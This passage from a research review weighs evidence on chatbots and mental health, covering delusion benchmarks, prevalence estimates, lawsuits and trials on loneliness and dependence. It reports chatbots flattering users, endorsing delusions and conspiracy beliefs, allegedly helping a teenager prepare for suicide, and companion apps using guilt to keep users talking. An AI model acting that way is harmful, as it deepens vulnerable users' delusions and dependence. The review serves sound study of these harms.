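The two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem on days 7 and 14 but never advised the user to talk to the chatbot less, even though the chatbot had become part of his delusion. On day 3, when the user was worried and sleeping badly, Claude Haiku 4.5 told him to stop talking to it and see a professional. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature, because a person at that stage may need reassurance and help with checking their fears against reality.

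The user in this test followed a fixed script in which he became psychotic whatever the chatbot replied. The results therefore show which models detected his psychosis, but not whether earlier detection would have helped him.

### Whether newer models are safer

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on newer models. They took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 users who had been harmed, replayed each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had a different model write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 types of behaviour, most of them harmful.

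| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content, such as claims of sentience | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or close personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Comparisons with the first column exaggerate the improvement, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, did much better when it answered the same messages again. The replay also left out features such as memory of earlier conversations, which may have made the original answers worse. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer, and shows that delusional content fell by about two-thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm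 in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots.

Other companies' models have improved less consistently. A version of Grok 4.20 released in 2026 produced delusional content in about 70% of replies, more than the replayed GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily either. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo (50.3% against 32.3%). The researchers found that neither greater size nor more time to reason reliably helped.

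Models still respond less safely in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Since severe cases often involve very long conversations, a test with short excerpts probably makes models look safer than they are for the people most at risk. The test may also make newer models look less safe than they are, because the excerpts contain the old chatbot's sycophantic answers and a newer model might never have let the conversation get that far. Only a test that follows a whole conversation with a user who responds to the model could show which effect is larger.

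Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also found that ChatGPT reinforced delusions less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but that substantial problems remained. When they tested nominally the same model two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. A good test result may therefore be out of date within weeks, and outsiders will know to repeat the test only if companies announce what they have changed.

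## Counting delusions and suicidal crises among chatbot users

Chat logs and tests of models show how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not how often this happens. Some evidence on frequency comes from OpenAI, which has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week, and from two research teams, one in Denmark and one in the United States, that have searched patients' records for harm linked to chatbots.

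### Three counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The three figures can't be added together because some people belong to more than one group.

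In Denmark, a team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. They found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. After reading the notes, they judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

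For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes. Of the 73 who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which the researchers classed as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

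| What was counted | People | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible psychosis or mania | about 560,000 | 800 million weekly users | one week in 2025 | 0.07% |
| OpenAI: suicidal planning or intent | about 1.2 million | 800 million weekly users | one week in 2025 | 0.15% |
| OpenAI: heightened attachment | about 1.2 million | 800 million weekly users | one week in 2025 | 0.15% |
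| Danish study: possible harm of any kind | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues: AI psychosis | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |

Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those whose chatbot use was harmless and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. People who are becoming psychotic might therefore turn to a chatbot for answers, so first episodes could be common in this group even if the chatbot made little difference.

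The researchers used "first episode" to mean a patient's first psychiatric presentation with psychotic symptoms. Those symptoms may have been developing for months by then, so the patient wasn't necessarily healthy before using the chatbot. In 18 of the 28 cases (64%), they classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms, in six as the object of the delusion, and in only three (11%) as a catalyst in a previously healthy person. 25 of the patients had taken psychiatric medication at some point. The study therefore mostly describes people who were already unwell or becoming so, although three catalyst cases are too few to show how rare they are.

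The team recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month, compared with one every four months before. GPT-4o's sycophancy may have contributed, but the number of people using chatbots was also growing quickly. ChatGPT went from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Press reports about AI psychosis probably also led more doctors to ask about chatbots. A fall in cases after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026 would be better evidence of GPT-4o's role, but the study ended only two months later.

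### Why the counts are not comparable

The OpenAI and Danish rows of the table both show 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania among all kinds of users in one week. The Danish team counted several types of harm, over almost three years, among people who were already psychiatric patients.

OpenAI's figures also come from software that flags worrying patterns in what people write, not from diagnoses. The company warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5,000 of every 10 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detects 80% of them, or 4,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 3,000 people, it will flag 7,000 people in total. That is 0.07% of users, but 43% of those flagged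 are false alarms. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to do this calculation with real numbers.

A weekly count can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. If the same 560,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The true number must lie between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the weekly figure alone.

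Health records have the opposite problem, because they mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or the doctor asked, and someone wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that doctors who know a patient uses a chatbot may still not know what the patient has told it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard therefore calls the 38 Danish patients "the tip of the iceberg", although he thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes. If staff recorded one case in ten, the real number would be 380, or 0.7% of the patients. But some of the 38 may not belong in the count, because a doctor can blame a chatbot for a relapse that would have happened without it.

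The denominators differ too. Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients include many who do not have psychosis and presumably many who have never used a chatbot, so 0.013% is not the risk for people with psychosis or for chatbot users. Bergson and colleagues write that their result "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which include 0.01% of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania. But there is no reason to expect a share of patients over 40 months to match a share of messages, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

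### The missing background rate

To estimate how many users a chatbot has made psychotic, researchers need a background rate as well as an accurate count of psychotic users. The background rate is the number of people who would have become psychotic over the same period without chatbots, and only cases above that number are excess cases.

If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, then 200,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would have one each year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it shortly before becoming ill, and some would have discussed their delusions with it. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 more cases a year. That would be a serious public health problem, but these patients would look much like the other 200,000.

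OpenAI's figure could also arise without any excess cases. If 0.3% of users already had a psychotic illness, and a quarter of them showed signs of it in a given week, OpenAI would find such signs in 0.075% of users.

A single hospital would struggle to notice a 10% increase in first episodes of psychosis. If it normally saw 100 a year, it would expect 110 after the increase, but the count can easily vary between 80 and 120 by chance alone. Reliably detecting the increase would take a group of hospitals with about 800 expected cases combined and a known, stable usual rate. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt study tested whether psychosis as a whole had become more common.

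Doctors' impressions don't settle the matter either. The Boston psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients when he began to read about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The Vanderbilt team began its study because clinicians there had seen more patients with AI-related delusions. Both impressions could be accurate, since doctors at one clinic may notice a few striking cases while those at another see no wave.

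Research on this question has barely begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 papers, of which only seven were mainly about AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested how chatbots answered scripted messages. The review found the strongest evidence for a different harm, which is that people did worse on mental tasks after delegating such tasks to a chatbot. A few experiments support a causal link for that harm. The review came out before the Vanderbilt study. It deliberately excluded papers on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

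*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes getting better numbers by having doctors report suspected cases as they arise and inviting patients to donate their chat logs. Researchers would then link both to later hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The linked data would show what tends to happen after different kinds of conversation, but estimating excess cases would also require a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots less or not at all.

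### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Company logs can at least show how often chatbots behave in ways that might cause harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or leading them to act against their values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations.

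The models classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Some of these users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude repeatedly told them that this was "CONFIRMED". But the category also covers invented information, so the figure isn't a count of delusions. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

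Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not reflect their own values, such as sending a message written by Claude and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 daily conversations with signs of distorted beliefs.

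The overall rates depend heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software conversations made up around 40% of the total. A chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if both answered each type of question the same way.

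Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, which fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic answers. Such conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in the models, in how much people trust them, or in who leaves ratings.

These estimates also have weaknesses. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own models. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might rate a conversation "moderate" that the models rated "severe". Each conversation was also rated separately, although harm often builds up over many conversations.

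### Suicides and lawsuits

Morrin describes three cases from 2025 in which people died after long exchanges with ChatGPT. In April a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly helped him prepare, and his parents sued OpenAI. The same month, a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in an encounter with police. The chatbot had encouraged his anger while claiming to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed. In August a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself. ChatGPT had appeared to support his belief that she had poisoned him and was spying on him.

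Besides OpenAI, the companies involved include Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* recounts that a family sued Character.AI after a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with one of its chatbots died by suicide.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court. In August Diel and colleagues still described the allegations in chatbot lawsuits as unadjudicated, meaning no court had decided whether they were true.

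As with psychosis, the number of deaths linked to chatbots can't show how many they caused. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 would die each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no influence. Chat logs can provide much stronger evidence in an individual case because they record what the chatbot wrote to someone at risk, but they can't show with certainty what the person would have done without it.

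A chatbot may also fail someone without encouraging them to do anything. In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Chatterjee (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot may have made her less likely to get help if she would otherwise have confided in one of them, but if she would have told nobody, it was the only place where she might have been persuaded to seek help.

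### Whether chatbots refer people to help

The woman's case shows why it matters whether a chatbot directs people in crisis to someone who can help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at recognising distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *Sensing but not alerting* (Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated conversations between ChatGPT and people with skin complaints. Some patients with such complaints have a delusion that parasites have infested their skin, so they may need a psychiatrist as well as a dermatologist.

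In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found that 91% of answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o. The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in normal use and should not be multiplied by 1.2 million suicidal users. The standard for judging answers is also imperfect, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of them.

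People with the cheapest access to chatbots may get the worst answers. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network), Shen and colleagues sent messages with psychotic content to three versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used. They note that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

As with delusions, answers can get worse in long conversations. Morrin cites a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. Even a long test can miss harm if it examines only the chatbot's words. Someone may stop sleeping or seeing friends because of the conversations, even though every answer looks safe.

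Refusing to continue a conversation may also be unsafe. Morrin compares it to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. Nobody has shown that the same applies to chatbots, but a model that immediately ends every conversation about suicide could score well on a safety test and still leave the user without support.

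### People who say a chatbot helped them

Some people say that a chatbot has helped them through a crisis. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. About 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. But the survey had no comparison group, suicidal thoughts often pass by themselves, and students whom Replika had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. This evidence is therefore about as strong as the case reports of harm. It makes it plausible that chatbots sometimes help, but not that they help more people than they harm.

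In the Danish records, Østergaard's team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or have company when they were lonely. These were in addition to the 38 whom chatbots may have harmed. Østergaard is sceptical of replacing therapists with chatbots and wants controlled trials first.

OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million suicidal users a week includes people whom ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it did not affect, in unknown proportions, so it can't be read as a count of people harmed. Hospital records are unlikely to reveal those proportions, because someone whose crisis passes during a conversation may never see a doctor.

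## Trials of chatbots, loneliness and dependence

A randomised trial can show whether chatbots do more good than harm on average, but only for outcomes common enough to measure. Suicidal crises are too rare for a trial of ordinary size, so researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots make people more or less lonely and whether users become dependent on them.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest of these trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of topic. Some people could discuss anything, some received a personal prompt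 each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

| Difference after four weeks | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
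| More time per day with the chatbot | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups. The differences are tiny, on scales of four or five points. The researchers also adjusted for how long people talked, which the type of chatbot affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias a comparison, so the differences aren't purely the result of random assignment.

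The last row is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less with other people. The researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but not for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier in the fourth, even if the chatbot had no effect.

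Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Voice and topic made little difference to loneliness at about five minutes of use a day.

### Replika compared with word games

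*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a smaller trial that included a group without a chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is several times the effect of leaving Facebook.

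Guingrich and Graziano also used mediation analysis to test whether one factor influenced another through a third. People who started with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers conclude that the desire to connect leads people to humanise the chatbot, which in turn increases its social impact.

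Random assignment doesn't support this conclusion, because it determined who used Replika, not how lonely they were or what they believed about its mind. People who take relationships seriously might both humanise a chatbot and notice more effects on their friendships. The measure of "impact" also ignored whether effects were good or bad. Participants rated the effect on their relationships from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers counted only the distance from 4, so answers of 2 and 6 got the same score. The result may identify who feels affected by a companion chatbot, but it doesn't show that humanising one is harmful.

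The participants did not seem to become dependent on Replika either. De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied dependence more closely by varying how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. This gave them five versions of the same model, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal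 interest in the user.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the chatbot versions once every weekday for four weeks. Half the conversations were about emotional and personal topics and half were about politics. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

People initially found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. A company that chose between them based on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users enjoy a warm chatbot in the long run.

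Users of the warmer versions did, however, become more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Both effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot and weaker for an extremely warm one. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model approached the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

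About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder at parting from it, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produces one additional case for every 23 users, equivalent to a rise from about 21% to 25%. For a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics, they estimate one additional case for every 11 users. But participants were classified by the direction of two trends, so small chance fluctuations could put someone in this group. The pattern is also much milder than the heightened attachment that OpenAI estimates in 0.15% of its weekly users.

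Using a warm chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with using a cold one (0.00 SD, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social connection did not change significantly either. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned to politics. They did no worse than people who had only one conversation, though that comparison was not randomised. The researchers therefore suspect that emotional conversations took up time without doing direct harm.

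### A chatbot or another person

In a Canadian trial, texting a stranger reduced loneliness more than chatting with a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend. For *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam was no more effective than journaling.

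Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. Li suspects that giving support matters as much as receiving it. De Freitas points out that the students with a human partner had briefly met in person beforehand, which may have helped. They had also gained an acquaintance on campus they could see again. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friendship, and the result might differ for a housebound person with few chances to meet anyone.

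Another trial tested whether a chatbot changes how people feel about the friends they already have. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans spend three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Chatbot users discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with other people.

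The researchers attribute this to users comparing the chatbot with their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 for users of the sycophantic one. If a chatbot makes friendship less satisfying in this way, a study that only counts hours spent with friends will not detect it. A trial would have to run longer than three weeks to show whether people eventually see less of friends they find less satisfying.

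### Trials in which a chatbot helped

Some trials did find that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. Over a week of daily use, people felt relief after each session, but it did not build up across sessions. De Freitas attributes the relief to users feeling heard. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known that they get from another person.

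These results are compatible with the Canadian trial if the relief is real but short-lived. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li compared loneliness before and after two weeks. Brief relief can still help someone who is alone at night, but it won't reduce loneliness in a population unless it lasts or helps people make friends.

The strongest evidence of a broader benefit comes from Flourish, an app built for wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app among American college students. Its AI coach, Sunnie, checks in with users and leads them into short activities based on wellbeing research. De Freitas, who worked on the trial, reports that students with the app had better emotional and general wellbeing, felt less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those without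 it.

The comparison group received no app, so some of the benefit may come from students expecting the app to help. Meta raised the same objection to its own deactivation study. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the activities and how much from the conversations. Because the participants were students in general, the trial doesn't show that a chatbot can treat depression or anxiety disorders. The trial does make it hard to argue that chatbots must harm wellbeing, and it suggests that their purpose and design matter.

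Good advice alone does not seem to improve wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but their wellbeing did not improve.

### Reddit users who took up Replika

Because trials last only weeks, researchers have also looked for longer-term effects in what people write online. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts for a quasi-experiment, a study that imitates a trial without assigning anyone at random. It had four steps:

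1. They identified 3,451 active Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.
2. They collected posts from three comparison groups: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants at all.
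3. They estimated each person's probability of belonging to the Replika group, called a propensity score, and compared people with similar scores.
4. They estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, as Braghieri and colleagues did for Facebook's arrival at colleges.

After taking up Replika, people wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which can be a healthy way of coping with a loss, but they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots, some said the chatbot gave them emotional support and a chance to practise social skills, while others said they relied on it too much and withdrew from people.

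Matching makes the groups similar only in characteristics the researchers can observe. If someone turned to Replika because of a divorce they had not yet mentioned on Reddit, their later posts about loneliness would look like an effect of the chatbot. The day someone first posts in a Replika forum also isn't necessarily the day they started using the chatbot. And a forum about AI companions gives people a new reason to write about being lonely.

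The company behind Replika may also have contributed to the distress that Yuan and colleagues measured. It removed the chatbot's erotic roleplay in early 2023, and the study identified users from posts made from January 2023 onwards. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which users responded to the removal with more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. Some of the distress in the study could therefore come from losing a companion, or from a sudden change in its personality. That would still be a harm of dependence, and a company can cause it among all its users with a single update.

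### How many people use chatbots for company

In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third of adults (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous 12 months. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of these users used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 5% used a product designed for companionship. Rules that cover only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

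Use is more common among teenagers. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which De Freitas cites, 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Figures are lower for narrower questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which 12% of American teenagers turned to chatbots for personal support.

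The broadest recent survey, by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) said they had an AI companion, and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Slashdot, *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Most of those with an AI companion must therefore also have had such a friendship. Even if everyone without one had an AI companion, 26% of all respondents would have both, or nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. But respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

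### Why loneliness may be a cause or an effect

Lonely people have a reason to seek out chatbots, and this alone could produce Gallup's result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others start using an AI companion. Of the 325 users, 150 (46%) would be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If the chatbot then ended loneliness for a fifth of its lonely users, 37% of users would still be lonely, which is more than among non-users even though the chatbot had reduced loneliness.

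There is evidence that people do select themselves in this way. De Freitas notes that 90% of the student Replika users surveyed by Maples and colleagues were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. DIGIT reports that in a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship.

The influence could also run the other way, if people spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise spend with friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. The researchers measured time with other people only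 in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use had reduced it or whether people with less company had turned to chatbots. People's involvement at the first survey did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

A Stanford-led team randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to stop using it for two weeks, which makes *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* better evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness. The break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, with no clear change in mood or general wellbeing. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Nearly 8% of those who stopped mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

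The result is still uncertain, because about 86% of the people who gave up AI completed the final survey but only 74% of the control group did. If the least lonely members of the control group dropped out, the estimated benefit of stopping would be too large. The researchers reweighted the data to account for the dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded.

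Removing a chatbot reduced loneliness, but adding Replika for three weeks did not increase it. The results may differ because ten minutes a day with a new chatbot changes little else in a person's life, while an established user may have stopped asking colleagues for help months ago. The Replika trial was also too small to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Loneliness is probably both a cause and an effect of chatbot use, and the two could reinforce each other, but no trial has followed people long enough to test this.

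### What a trial of months or years would need to measure

A longer trial would need a group that uses chatbots little or not at all, but such people are increasingly hard to recruit, and asking others to avoid AI for a year is unrealistic. Researchers could instead pay a random group of regular users to stop using chatbots for personal conversations, or work with a company to give some users a version that encourages them to contact friends. The second design would not measure the total effect of chatbots, but it could run for years inside an ordinary product.

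Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring loneliness, time with other people and chatbot use at least three times to help establish which changes first. They also recommend continuous records of use, because people remember their habits poorly. Researchers would also need to record which version of the model people were using. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's updates, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed during their study.

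Trials should measure dependence separately, for example by asking whether people try to cut down and fail, and how they feel when the chatbot is unavailable. They should also record how the chatbot responds when people try to leave. De Freitas describes an audit in which five companion apps used guilt or similar tactics when users said goodbye, which kept them talking for longer. Separate results for isolated adults, teenagers and people with a history of mental illness would show whether a few people are seriously harmed, or greatly helped, even when the average effect is small.

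To learn about collective harm, researchers would have to survey users' friends and relatives too. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend also loses company. Trials could measure this effect by assigning whole student residences or year groups to different conditions, as the Bradford trial is designed to do for social media.

A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group at the end to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD. If the same share dropped out as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit about 17,000 per group, and even more if they assigned whole residences instead of individuals.

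## Many people relying on the same chatbots for knowledge

A chatbot can make a group's answers less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 11 committee members each research a question alone, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all instead accept the same chatbot's answer, which is wrong 5% of the time, each member is more accurate. But they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often as before.

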